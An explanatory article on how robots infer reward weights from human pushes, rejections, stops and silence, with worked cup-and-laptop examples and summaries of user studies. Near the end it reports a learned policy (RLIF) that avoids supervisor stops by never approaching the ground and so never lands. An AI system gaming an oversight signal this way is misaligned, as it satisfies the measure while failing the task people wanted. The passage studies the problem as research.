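# Inferring Reward Weights from Human Corrections, and Why the Weights Are Underdetermined

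## Corrections, features and reward weights

Learning from human corrections is a branch of robotics and machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from the times when that person pushes it, stops it, overrules it or edits its output. The system usually has to trade off several goals. A robot arm carrying coffee across a desk should move quickly, keep the cup upright and stay clear of the electronics, but no single path is best for all three. Designers can set the balance by hand, but they may get it wrong, and people want different balances. When someone shoves the arm aside, they give evidence of the balance they want, but the evidence is incomplete because many balances would explain the same shove.

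Robot controllers traditionally ignored such evidence. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, an arm behaves like a spring centred on its planned path: it gives way when pushed and returns when released. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, describe a robot that carries a mug too high above a table. Its owner pushes the arm down, but it rises when released and the owner has to push again. They argued that a deliberate push is information about the robot's objective, since a person who agreed with the plan would have no reason to interfere. In their user study, participants pushed a seven-jointed arm to correct the angle of its cup, its height above a table and its route over a laptop. In all three tasks, participants used less force and spent less time in contact with an arm that learned from their pushes than with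 the spring-like one. The researchers had chosen the desired behaviour and shown it to the participants, so the study tests whether pushes can convey a known objective and is weaker evidence about how people push when the objective is their own.

### Plans, features and the linear reward

A plan, written ξ, is the path a robot intends to follow from start to goal. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as speed or distance from a laptop. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, score each feature between 0 and 1 at every moment and add the scores up along the path. The resulting list of totals is Φ(ξ). Each feature has a weight, the list of weights is θ, and the reward of a plan is the weighted sum

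R(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + θₙΦₙ(ξ).

The robot searches for the path with the highest reward under its current weights, θ. The person judges the path by different weights, which the robot cannot observe directly. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) writes these true weights as θ*, and the aim of learning is to bring θ close to θ*.

The ratios between weights determine how the reward trades one feature against another. If a plan loses an amount d of feature 1, it must gain d·θ₁/θ₂ of feature 2 to keep the same reward, so θ₁/θ₂ is an exchange rate. With weights of 2 for speed and 1 for clearance, a plan must gain two units of clearance to make up for each unit of speed it loses. Weights of 20 and 10 give the same exchange rate and rank all plans in the same order.

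The linear form imposes two restrictions. Features trade off at a constant rate, so an extra unit of clearance adds the same reward whether a plan has almost none or plenty, unless the designer builds diminishing returns into the feature. And the sum includes only the features someone supplied; Bajcsy and colleagues take that list as given. Losey and colleagues also subtract a penalty, λ‖u‖², where u is the force the person applies and λ is a positive constant, because the robot should do the task well without relying on the person to steer.

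### Kinds of human act

An intervention is any act by which a person interrupts the system. Interventions differ in how much of an alternative they supply. A correction replaces the system's plan with one the person prefers, as when someone pushes a robot arm lower or rewrites a sentence. A rejection refuses a plan without offering another. A stop halts the system mid-motion. In a takeover, the person controls the system for a while and then hands control back. *MILE* (2025) uses a typical takeover procedure, in which an operator watches the robot and may take control at any timestep, and the system records the steps with and without intervention.

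All of these differ from a full demonstration, in which a person performs the whole task while the robot records. Demonstrations cover the situations a competent person gets into, but a learner's mistakes soon take it into others. One remedy is to have an expert say what to do in every situation the learner reaches, but that takes a lot of work. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) presents interventions as a way to avoid both problems, because the expert acts only where the learner has gone wrong. On a driving task, its method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples, or about one minute, of expert control.

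Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, give reasons for caution about treating a takeover as a short demonstration. They had eight participants supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, which produced 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. To grade each action, they trained reference value functions, which estimate how much success a robot can still expect from a given situation. People stepped in when the robot's progress over the preceding stretch had stalled or reversed, though its latest action was hardly worse just before a takeover than at other times. Once in control, they acted less well than in their own demonstrations. The evidence comes from only eight people and a simulator, and the grades depend on the accuracy of the reference functions. Still, the results make it useful to split a takeover into two pieces of evidence, when the person stepped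 in and how they then steered, and to trust the steering less than a demonstration.

Existing systems use different parts of a correction. According to the survey in *UniIntervene++* (2026), Sirius uses the human's actions as labels to imitate and also as a sign of how much the human trusts the robot. RLIF attaches a negative reward to the moment of takeover, so it does not require the assumption that the human steered well. HIL-SERL stores the human's actions with both its demonstrations and the robot's own experience.

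### From an act to a comparison between plans

The reward R applies to plans, so it does not apply directly to a shove or a press of the off button. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every such act as a choice. This requires the set of options the person was choosing from, which may never have been stated explicitly, and a grounding function, which maps each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. With both, the act can be read as a statement that one plan is at least as good as others.

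| Human act | Options | Behaviour each option stands for | Resulting comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking one of two plans | The two plans | The plan itself | Picked plan ≥ other plan |
| Full demonstration | Every possible path | The path itself | Demonstrated path ≥ every other path |
| Push | Every push possible at that moment | The robot's plan, deformed by that push | Plan after this push ≥ plan after any other push |
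| Supplying an improved plan | The robot's plan and the improved one | The plan itself | Improved plan ≥ robot's plan |
| Stop | Stop, or do nothing | The path so far and then standing still, or the whole plan | Halted path ≥ whole plan |
| Punishing (a rejection) | Reward, or punish | The robot's plan, or the plan the person had expected | Expected plan ≥ robot's plan |

The last row is based on experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how it did relative to their expectations. The learner has not been shown the plan they expected. Jeon and colleagues do not list takeovers among the acts they cover, but the recipe extends to them naturally. The person can either steer or leave the robot alone, and the recipe compares the steered path with the one the robot would have taken.

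Their toy example shows how much the option set matters. A robot has to reach a goal square without crossing a rug. From a demonstration of the right path, the learner can infer that the goal is worth reaching, because the person could have shown many paths that never get there. A push that moves the robot off the rug is evidence only about keeping the rug clean, because every path the person could have produced by pushing still ends at the goal.

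But the option set is an assumption, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a designer who guesses it wrongly will draw wrong conclusions about the reward. For example, a designer could assume that a person who pushes an arm has picked the best of all possible pushes, or only that the push led to something better than leaving the arm alone, as in the fourth row of the table. The weaker assumption seems much more likely to hold for an untrained person with one hand on a heavy arm.

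People also make mistakes, so the account makes the choice probabilistic. The probability of choosing option c from the set C is

P(c | θ) = exp(β·R(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·R(ψ(c′))),

where ψ is the grounding function and the sum runs over all options c′ in C. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option wins almost every time. With two options whose rewards differ by 0.2, a person with β = 1 picks the better one about 55% of the time and a person with β = 10 about 88% of the time. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by asking which distribution assumes least about someone who, on average, comes within a fixed margin of the best reward. A wider margin corresponds to a smaller β.

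### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The formula lets a learner infer the weights from an act using Bayes' rule. The prior is the probability of a weight setting before the act. The likelihood is the probability of the observed act if that setting were the true one, and it comes from a formula like the one above. The posterior is the probability of the setting after the act. Bayes' rule multiplies each setting's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the sum of these products so that the posteriors add up to one. One simulation by Losey and colleagues allows just two settings, one in which the person wants the cup carried near the table and one in which they do not care, and gives the first a prior of 0.1. Suppose, with made-up likelihoods, that a downward push has probability 0.8 under the first setting and 0.2 under the second. The products are 0.08 and 0.18, so the posterior of the first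 setting is 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31, which is roughly three times its prior but still lower than the posterior of the second.

### How one push becomes a whole plan

A push lasts a moment and touches the arm at one point of its path, but computing the reward requires a complete plan. *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017) provides a way to turn the push into such a plan, although the paper was not about rewards. In its method, a push reshapes the stretch of path just ahead of the robot, so the person does not have to keep hold of the arm. Of the countless possible reshaped paths, the method chooses the one that best balances moving with the person's force against keeping jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) low. Low jerk is characteristic of human reaching movements. The new stretch must also meet the old path at both ends with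 the same position and velocity, to avoid jolting the person.

The solution is a smooth bump of fixed shape whose height is proportional to the force. A parameter μ sets the proportion. The larger μ is, the further a given force moves the plan, and when μ is close to zero the plan hardly moves.

Bajcsy and colleagues took over the idea to estimate the plan the person has in mind:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U.

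Here ξ_R is the robot's plan, ξ_H is the intended plan, and U is a list with the human's force at the moment of contact and zeros everywhere else. The matrix A defines what counts as a small change to a path, and its inverse spreads the push to neighbouring points. Suppose a path has five points with fixed ends, and someone lifts the middle point by 4 cm. If A measures only the total displacement of the points, the smallest change lifts that one point and leaves a spike, with displacements of 0, 0, 4, 0 and 0 cm. If A penalises differences between neighbouring displacements, the smallest change bends the whole path, with displacements of 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 cm.

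The intended plan is therefore an estimate, because the person supplied one force and the engineer supplied μ and A. Bajcsy and colleagues built A from accelerations, while Losey and colleagues later used velocities. For the same push, a larger μ makes the inferred change bigger. Someone who only wanted the cup to clear a stapler will get a path that is also higher before and after the stapler.

The robot could adopt the deformed path and learn nothing about the weights. Losey and colleagues simulated a person who wanted a cup kept away from a laptop, and compared a robot that only deformed its path with one that used the deformed paths to re-estimate its weights. The second robot needed fewer corrections and less human effort, and it avoided the laptop on its own after four corrections. New weights also affect the robot's motion in places where the person made no correction. If someone pushes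 the arm closer to one table, a robot that has changed its weights will move closer to the next table as well.

### A cup, a laptop and one push

In this example with invented numbers, a robot carries a cup across a desk, past an open laptop. The three features are speed, clearance from the laptop and uprightness of the cup. Each is averaged over the path on a scale from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The robot's current weights are θ = (1.0, 0.2, 0.5). Its plan scores (0.9, 0.2, 0.8), so it moves fast and keeps the cup fairly level but passes close to the laptop. The person pushes the arm away from the laptop, and the deformed plan scores (0.6, 0.8, 0.7).

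Subtracting the robot's plan from the deformed one gives the feature difference, ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R).

| Feature | Current weight | Robot's plan | Plan after the push | ΔΦ | Weight × ΔΦ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.30 |
| Clearance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.6 | +0.12 |
| Uprightness | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.05 |

The robot's plan has a reward of 1.34 and the plan after the push has a reward of 1.11, so θ·ΔΦ = −0.23. The person has therefore made the plan worse by the robot's current weights. The weight on speed is five times the weight on clearance, so the 0.6 gain in clearance offsets only a 0.12 loss in speed. The push reduced speed by 0.3 and also reduced uprightness.

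## What one correction rules out

If the person pushed the arm in order to improve the plan, their true weights θ* must rank the two plans the opposite way from the robot's current weights:

θ*·Φ(ξ_H) > θ*·Φ(ξ_R).

Subtracting the right side from the left gives

θ*·ΔΦ > 0.

In the running example, ΔΦ = (−0.3, +0.6, −0.1). Multiplying by ten and moving the negative terms across turns the condition into

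6 × clearance weight > 3 × speed weight + uprightness weight.

The robot's current weights put 1.2 on the left and 3.5 on the right, so the push rules them out.

The derivation's only assumption about the person is that the corrected plan is better by their own standards. The probabilistic choice formula gives the same inequality in the limit as β goes to infinity, where the person never picks the worse plan. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use this limit to write demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops as inequalities of the same form. They use ≥ instead of >, which allows for a person who finds the two plans equally good.

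### Half of weight space

With three features, each weight setting is a point in three-dimensional space. The settings with θ·ΔΦ = 0 form a plane through the origin, at right angles to ΔΦ. The correction keeps the half of the space on ΔΦ's side of the plane and rules out the rest. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never moves a setting across the plane, so *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) scales every weight list to length 1, which leaves n − 1 unknowns for n weights. Three weights then become a point on a sphere, and one correction keeps a hemisphere.

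One correction still leaves a hemisphere of possible directions. Even if ΔΦ happened to point exactly along the true weights, making the average of the remaining directions exactly right, most of those directions would still be far from the truth. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) makes this point to justify scoring a learner by the average closeness of its candidates to the truth, with 1 as a perfect score. In this case, with three features and every remaining direction equally likely, the score is only 0.5.

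### Four explanations of the same push

The settings in this table all satisfy the inequality.

| Explanation | Weights (speed, clearance, uprightness) | 6 × clearance | 3 × speed + uprightness | θ·ΔΦ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance matters more | (1, 0.6, 0.5) | 3.6 | 3.5 | +0.01 |
| Clearance matters far more | (1, 3, 0.5) | 18 | 3.5 | +1.45 |
| Speed matters less | (0.2, 0.2, 0.5) | 1.2 | 1.1 | +0.01 |
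| The person wants the cup tilted | (1, 0.2, −2) | 1.2 | 1.0 | +0.02 |

These settings lead to different behaviour. Suppose the robot finds an even wider detour that gains another 0.1 of clearance and loses another 0.2 of speed. Only a robot that gives clearance a weight of 3 would take it. Now suppose a plan tips the cup, so that uprightness falls by 0.5 and nothing else changes. The plan gains 1.0 in reward if uprightness has a weight of −2, and loses 0.25 under each of the other settings.

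The push fits a wish to tilt the cup as well as it fits the other explanations, because uprightness fell when the arm moved. Most people would dismiss this explanation at once, based on what they know about cups. A designer can exclude this setting by requiring every weight to be zero or more. That restriction is a prior belief, and it would be wrong for a robot that empties cups into a sink. It also does not help to choose among the remaining three settings, because none of them has a negative weight.

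### Several corrections make a cone

Further corrections can rule out some of the explanations. Suppose the robot then swings too wide, and the person pushes the arm back towards the laptop to save time, with ΔΦ = (+0.4, −0.2, 0). This requires 2 × speed weight > clearance weight, which rules out (1, 3, 0.5). Later the person levels the cup, which slows the arm slightly, with ΔΦ = (−0.1, 0, +0.3). This requires 3 × uprightness weight > speed weight, which rules out (1, 0.2, −2). "Clearance matters more" and "speed matters less" both remain possible.

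The consistent set contains every weight setting that satisfies all the inequalities so far. It is a cone with its tip at the origin, because any positive multiple of a setting in the set is also in the set, and so is any mixture of two such settings. The three corrections in the example force the speed weight to be positive, so we can set it to 1. The clearance weight must then lie between about 0.56 and 2, and the uprightness weight between about 0.33 and 9. The corrections therefore fix the clearance weight to within a factor of four but constrain the uprightness weight only loosely.

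How much a new correction removes depends on how it differs from earlier ones. After one correction, a second removes a share of the remaining directions equal to the angle between the two feature differences divided by 180 degrees. The push back towards the laptop points about 142 degrees away from the original push, so it removes about 79% of the hemisphere. If the person had instead repeated the original push a little more gently, losing 0.2 of speed rather than 0.3, the two feature differences would be about 8 degrees apart and the repeat would remove less than 5%. All the settings removed by the repeat have a negative weight on speed, so it would remove nothing if the designer had already excluded negative weights.

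Larian and colleagues measure ambiguity as the volume of the consistent set, counting only weight lists of length 1 or less. In a simulated environment with five pieces of feedback of each kind, corrections left a larger consistent set than demonstrations did. A demonstration produces an inequality for every alternative to the shown behaviour, while a correction produces only one.

### Corrections that give only a direction

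Halving every entry of ΔΦ leaves the inequality unchanged, so it does not depend on the length of ΔΦ. The size of the push still matters, because the deformed plan has to be better than the original and a push in the right direction can go too far. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) designed a method that ignores size. Their robot minimises a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. They assume only that a very small step in the direction of the correction would lower the true cost.

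Suppose a robot has a single control, the best setting is 10, and the reward falls with distance from 10. If the size of a correction counts, a correction from 6 must add between 0 and 8, because a larger one would leave the robot further from 10 than it started. A correction from 9 must add between 0 and 2. The allowed range shrinks as the robot improves, so a person is most likely to overcorrect when the robot is nearly right. If only the direction counts, any upward correction is valid from either setting.

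With many controls, the valid directions are those within 90 degrees of the steepest way down, and they always fill half the input space, the space of robot commands such as joint torques or rotor thrusts. The method uses the raw push at the moment it occurs, so it does not need to construct an intended plan from it. For shaky users, Jin and colleagues relax the assumption further by letting the robot average several corrections to the same plan, so only the average has to point in a valid direction.

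### Why the cut passes through the current guess

Each directional correction again gives a linear inequality, h·θ* + b < 0. The robot calculates h and b from the direction of the push and its model of its own motion. The constant b comes from a term in the cost that penalizes missing the goal and has no adjustable weight. Doubling the other weights therefore changes their size relative to that term, so the boundary need not pass through the origin. The search begins with a box that sets a lower and upper limit for each weight, and every correction cuts off part of it.

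The boundary always passes through the current guess, θ_k. The robot's plan minimises the cost under θ_k, and at a minimum a very small change in any direction leaves the cost level. The person's nudge therefore brings no gain or loss under θ_k, which puts θ_k on the line between the weights that make the nudge a gain and those that make it a loss. In the cup example, the current weights were on the wrong side of the boundary, at −0.23, because the push counted as a whole new plan. Ignoring the size of the push loses that margin but relies on an assumption that people are more likely to meet.

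The person's correction sets the angle of the cut, which passes through the robot's current guess. If that guess is near the edge of the region, the cut may remove only a sliver, so Jin and colleagues fit the largest possible ellipsoid inside the region and use its centre as the next guess. In one participant's game with a simulated arm, the weight on the angle of the second joint could lie between −3 and 3, and the first guess was 0. After the participant pressed the left key, the next guess was −1.5, the middle of the lower half of the range. A second press of the same key moved the guess to about −2.

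With r weights, each cut through this centre removes at least 1/r of the remaining volume. A cut through the region's centre of gravity would remove at least 37% regardless of the number of weights, but that centre takes more computation to find. The researchers use the 1/r guarantee to derive an upper limit on the number of corrections needed to shrink the region to a chosen volume. For a simulated arm with five weights, the limit was 83.

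The convergence theorem requires that the starting box contain the true weights, that the supplied features be able to express the person's cost, and that the robot plan optimally, at least locally, for its current guess. Every correction, after any averaging, must also point in a direction that lowers the cost under the same true weights. Even then, the theorem bounds only the volume of the remaining region, and a region with a small volume can be long and thin. With two weights, a strip 4 units long and 0.01 wide has the same area as a square with sides of 0.2. Jin and colleagues treat the threshold as a rough indicator of how far the guess is from the true weights, which is reasonable only if the corrections have narrowed the region in every direction.

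### Tests with people

Jin and colleagues recruited 17 volunteers from an engineering college, five of whom had no background in robotics or a related field. The volunteers played two simulated games, teaching a robot arm to reach a target around an obstacle in one and a quadrotor drone to fly through a gate and land in the other. The robot had no information about the obstacle or the gate. Each person played five rounds of each game with the directional method and five with an earlier method that also uses the size of each correction, which Bajcsy and colleagues used for pushes on a robot arm. The researchers varied the order and did not tell participants which method was running. A round failed if the robot had not succeeded after 20 corrections in the arm game or 15 in the quadrotor game.

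| Average result | Arm, direction only | Arm, size counts | Quadrotor, direction only | Quadrotor, size counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 97.65% | 80% | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 | 3.27 | 12.20 |
| Failed rounds before steady success | 0 | 0.82 | 0 | 0.24 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in failed early quadrotor rounds. The reduction in corrections is large, but ignoring size may not account for all of it, because the two methods also update the weights differently. One moves to the centre of the remaining region, and the other takes a step of fixed scale along ΔΦ. The interface may also have mattered, since participants indicated size by how long they held down a key, which is less natural than pushing harder on a robot arm.

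Success in these games means good motion, which is easier to achieve than correct weights. In a separate pendulum simulation, the motion matched the desired motion after about 10 corrections, while the weights took about 20 corrections to reach their true values.

One person, who was new to the work and had practised on the simulated game, tested the method on a real quadrotor. The first flight missed the gate on the right, and the second was too low. On the third, the drone came too close to the left pillar and triggered an automatic stop, but the correction the person had already entered still counted. The fourth flight went through the gate and landed on the target. Three corrections were enough, but one run by one user is little evidence of how reliably the method would work for others.

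### Learning a safety limit

Sometimes a person wants to set a limit that the robot must respect no matter what it gains elsewhere. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) keep the robot's task cost fixed and learn a weighted sum of features that must stay below zero for a plan to count as safe. The robot uses model predictive control (MPC), repeatedly planning a short stretch ahead and carrying out only the first step. Its planner adds to the task cost a penalty that grows without bound as the plan approaches the limit.

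The method assumes that a person's corrections point, on average, in a direction that lowers the task cost plus a penalty based on the person's own limit. It also assumes that the person corrects the robot while the plan is still safe by their standard, because a correction after a crash is useless. Each assumption gives a linear inequality, so one correction leaves only the settings in the overlap of two half-spaces. The correction's direction sets a boundary that passes through the current guess, and its timing sets a second boundary that can rule out more settings.

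As before, the guarantee depends on the starting box. If the box contains a small region of acceptable weights, the guess lands inside that region after a limited number of corrections. If the box misses the region, the set of remaining weights shrinks onto the box's edge, so a final guess very close to the edge is a warning that the box may not contain acceptable weights. In a simulated pendulum task with the true weights deliberately left out of the box, the guesses moved towards the edge and the algorithm stopped after the seventh correction.

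Xie and colleagues then tested the method with 15 university participants, who played ten trials of each of two simulated games, flying a drone through a gate and reaching an arm through a slot. In each game, about 89% of trials succeeded, averaging 15.7 corrections per success for the drone and 16.5 for the arm. The same people taught a real arm to pour water into a sink as it moved past. They succeeded in 84% of trials, averaging 6.9 corrections. None of these tests compared the method with a rival.

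The corrections in the drone game were also similar to one another. All the targets were higher than the gate, so the drone kept flying too high and people mostly corrected it near the gate's top edge. The learned limit matched the top edge and left out the bottom one. The researchers expect the drone to fail if given a target below the gate. More corrections near the top edge would not have helped, and the researchers recommend lower targets so that people have a reason to correct the drone near the bottom edge.

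### When a correction is wrong

Failed trials in the safety study came mainly from mistaken corrections that ruled out the true weights. In one drone trial, a participant pressed "up" by mistake at the start and never managed to recover the flight. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in methods that learn by comparing pairs of plans, one false answer removes the true reward from the set of candidates. Because the set can only shrink, later answers cannot bring it back. The same reasoning applies to corrections.

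A small error can make the robot discard the true weights. Suppose the true weights in the cup example are (1, 0.6, 0.5), which satisfied the inequality by a margin of only 0.01. If the person pushes slightly too far, so that speed falls by 0.35 instead of 0.3, the condition becomes 6 × clearance weight > 3.5 × speed weight + uprightness weight. The true weights give 3.6 on the left and 4.0 on the right, so the robot discards them. An engineer who sets μ, the scale of the plan's deformation, a little too high could cause the same error even if the push was good.

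Directional corrections avoid this kind of overshoot, but a push in the wrong direction does just as much harm. If the participant in the arm game had pressed right instead of left, the cut would have kept the range from 0 to 3. A true weight of −1.5 would then be excluded, and correct key presses could only bring the guess down towards 0. The robot would not detect the mistake, because every cut passes through a point inside the region, so some settings always survive and the data never appear contradictory. A check for guesses near the edge of the original box would also miss the error, because 0 is in the middle of the box.

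The risk of ruling out the true weights grows with the number of corrections. If each correction independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the true weights have about a 46% chance of remaining after 15 corrections. People in the drone game succeeded far more often than that, which is possible because other weights can also produce acceptable flights.

Averaging several corrections before ruling out any weight settings reduces the risk. The 2025 method allows for up to a fixed number of false answers in each batch. If that number is two in ten, the method keeps any setting that agrees with at least eight of the answers. But when all ten answers are correct, they rule out less than they could have. Softer methods never remove a setting and only lower its probability when a correction counts against it.

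## What rejections, stops and silence add

People often react to a robot's plan without supplying an alternative. They press "no", hit the stop button, or watch and do nothing. The learner then has to infer what the person compared the plan with, because that comparison affects what the reaction reveals about the weights.

### Rejecting a plan

A bare rejection implies only that some available plan is better than the robot's. In the cup example, suppose the robot has two alternatives. The wide plan is the one the push produced, with ΔΦ = (−0.3, +0.6, −0.1). The steady plan slows down to keep the cup level, with ΔΦ = (−0.2, 0, +0.2). A person who rejects the robot's plan may have either of them in mind, so the true weights only have to satisfy one of these conditions:

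6 × clearance weight > 3 × speed weight + uprightness weight, or

uprightness weight > speed weight.

The rejection rules out the settings that fail both conditions, meaning those under which the robot's plan was the best of the three. These make up about 28% of all directions, whereas the push rules out 50%. Each additional alternative gives the person another possible reason to say no. If the robot could have taken any of thousands of paths, a rejection may rule out little more than the robot's current weights and settings very close to them.

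The remaining set is also not convex, so the average of two sets of weights in it can fall outside it. The weights (1, 0.8, 0.2) satisfy the clearance condition and the weights (1, 0.1, 1.2) satisfy the uprightness condition, but their average, (1, 0.45, 0.7), satisfies neither. A robot that averages its surviving candidates could therefore end up with weights that favour the plan the person refused. Moving to the centre of the remaining region, as Jin and colleagues' directional method does, has the same problem. The learner can treat each possible reason as a separate case, but ten rejections with two alternatives each give up to 1,024 combinations of reasons.

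If the learner compared the refused plan with the one the person expected, as Jeon and colleagues do for punishments, the refusal would again give a simple half-space of weights. But the learner has to guess the expected plan.

### Stopping the robot

In the same framework, a stop means that halting is at least as good as carrying on. Both options share the part before the stop, so it cancels out, leaving a comparison between standing still and the rest of the plan.

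Suppose the person stops the arm halfway along its path. The arm would have kept a speed score of 0.9 throughout, while its clearance score fell from 0.3 in the first half to 0.1 in the second. After the stop, its speed score is 0, its clearance score stays at 0.3 and the cup's angle does not change. Averaged over the whole path, ΔΦ = (−0.45, +0.1, 0), so the clearance weight must be at least 4.5 times the speed weight. The original push required a ratio of only about 0.58, with an uprightness weight of 0.5. The stop implies a much higher ratio because it halves the average speed score for a small gain in clearance.

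Taken literally, this stop contradicts the earlier push back towards the laptop, which required a ratio below 2. The person may have feared something outside the three features, such as a collision, or may not have meant the arm to stand still for good. Someone who expects to reset the arm and let it try again is comparing the rest of the plan with a fresh attempt, so the stop amounts to a rejection. The person also has to guess what the robot was about to do. If they stopped it because they expected it to hit the laptop, the comparison involves a path the robot never planned.

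### Silence and the cost of intervening

Doing nothing is informative if a person who disliked the plan would have acted. Let c be the effort and time that intervening takes, measured in units of reward (the earlier choice formula used c for an option). Assume people intervene exactly when the best available correction gains more than c. A push then implies θ·ΔΦ > c for the change the person made, while silence implies θ·ΔΦ ≤ c for every change the person could have made. The inequalities for silence must all hold together, so silence, unlike a rejection, leaves a convex set of possible weights.

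Take c = 0.1, a speed weight of 1 and an uprightness weight of 0.5, and write w for the clearance weight. The first push in the cup example gives

−0.3 + 0.6w − 0.05 > 0.1, so w > 0.75.

Without the cost, the limit was about 0.58. The person went to some trouble, so they must care more about clearance than the bare inequality requires. Later the robot proposes another plan, and a push would have changed its features by (−0.2, +0.2, 0). The person leaves it alone, which gives

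−0.2 + 0.2w ≤ 0.1, so w ≤ 1.5.

Pushes away from the laptop can only raise the lower limit on the clearance weight. Corrections provide an upper limit only once the robot swings too wide and someone pushes it back. Silence provides one sooner, because a person with a clearance weight of 3 would have thought the second push worth the effort.

Fixing the cost c at 0.1 also gives the weights a scale, so multiplying them all by ten now makes a difference. Under the weights (1, 1.2, 0.5), the push gained 0.37 and the missing push would have gained 0.04, so the person's behaviour makes sense. If all three weights were ten times larger, the missing push would have gained 0.4 and the person should have made it. If they were ten times smaller, the first push would have gained only 0.037 and the person should not have made it. Together, the push and the silence allow multiples of these weights between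 about 0.27 and 2.5. But silence limits the scale only if the missing push would have improved the plan. Under (1, 0.9, 0.5), it would have made the plan slightly worse, and making the weights larger would not turn it into an improvement.

All of this relies on knowing c. The limits move as c changes:

| Cost of intervening, c | The push implies w above | Silence implies w of at most |
|---|---|---|
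| 0 | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 3.5 |

If c could be any positive number, every clearance weight above 0.58 fits both acts, because a very high weight can be paired with a very high c, so the silence rules out nothing. The scale of the weights can no longer be determined either, because multiplying the weights and c by the same number leaves the person's behaviour unchanged. Guessing c is risky, because a wrong model of the person can leave a robot worse off than if it had kept its prior. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found this for people with systematic biases.

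Silence is also uninformative if the person was not watching. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they were, and that an attentive person would stay silent if w = 1 but push if w = 2. Silence then has probability 1 under w = 1 and 0.5 under w = 2, so it favours w = 1 by only two to one. Ten silences in a row would favour it by 1,024 to one if the person's attention varied independently from plan to plan. But if they had either watched all ten plans or missed all ten, the ratio would still be two to one. Robots run for long stretches without interruption, so a learner that treats every silence as separate evidence can quickly become far too confident.

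The designer must also decide which corrections the person could have made. If the list includes a push the person could not make or did not think of, its absence places a false constraint on the inferred weights.

### When people actually intervene

In the eight-person study of simulated manipulation described earlier, Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people stepped in after progress had stalled, rather than as soon as a correction was worth the trouble, as a cost threshold would predict. In their model, V(t) is a reference value function's estimate of the robot's expected success at step t. If V(t) − V(t − k) is below a threshold δ, the model uses a higher probability of intervention, and otherwise a lower one. The researchers tried every window k from 1 to 32 steps with thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept one setting for all people and tasks.

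They then tested three models on held-out data. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that people actually made, and recall is the share of people's interventions that the model predicted.

| Model of when people intervene | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| At random, at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| When the robot's latest action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| When recent progress has stalled | 17.5% | 60.6% |

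The progress model is the best of the three, but more than four in five of the interventions it predicted did not happen. A learner that took each of those silences as approval would repeatedly have drawn the wrong conclusion. Some of the errors may be cases where the model predicted an intervention slightly too early. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe participants as intervening when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the briefing used similar words, it may have encouraged them to intervene for those reasons.

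*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) supports the finding that history matters. Its model of correction timing used several features of the robot's motion and consistently outperformed one based only on how good the motion was. Adding the timing to the first moment of contact also helped predict a correction's goal before the person had finished making it. It is therefore unsafe to treat the quiet seconds before a takeover as approval, since the person may already have been losing patience.

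The threshold can be estimated from the interventions instead of guessed. *OopsieRecover* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to propose a cost for the robot's behaviour. The method sets the threshold to the lowest cost in a short window before the person stepped in. It then checks that the behaviour before the intervention costs more than the human's correction, and requests a revised cost if the check fails. The estimate assumes that the person acted because the cost reached this level. A longer window can lower the threshold but not raise it, so the engineer's choice of window length partly determines how much the person appears to tolerate.

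### Learning from stops alone

Robots can also learn from stops without estimating a reward. They learn a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The simplest goal is a policy that people do not interrupt. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, show why that goal is usually too weak.

Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The descriptions of all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces in many dimensions. The rate of stops is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the policies with the fewest stops all lie on one face. That face contains a single policy if the supervisor stops every departure from the best action, but it is large and contains many poor policies if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one situation. They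 measure how informative the stops are by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on the face.

In one experiment, a simulated supervisor stopped a spacecraft whenever it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF, which penalises the moment of intervention, learned to avoid stops by staying away from the ground, and never landed. Pronovost and colleagues' method, RIFT, learned to land. It gives a reward of −1 for a stop and 0 otherwise, and adds a penalty for departing from an initial policy learned from demonstrations.

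The supervisors in the main tests were computer policies that stopped the robot when the value of its action was more than a threshold B below that of the best action. Raising B, like raising the cost c, lets more bad behaviour pass in silence. The researchers also made the supervisors slow, inattentive or overcautious.

| Supervisor | Success with RLIF | Success with RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and accurate | 62–66% | 99% |
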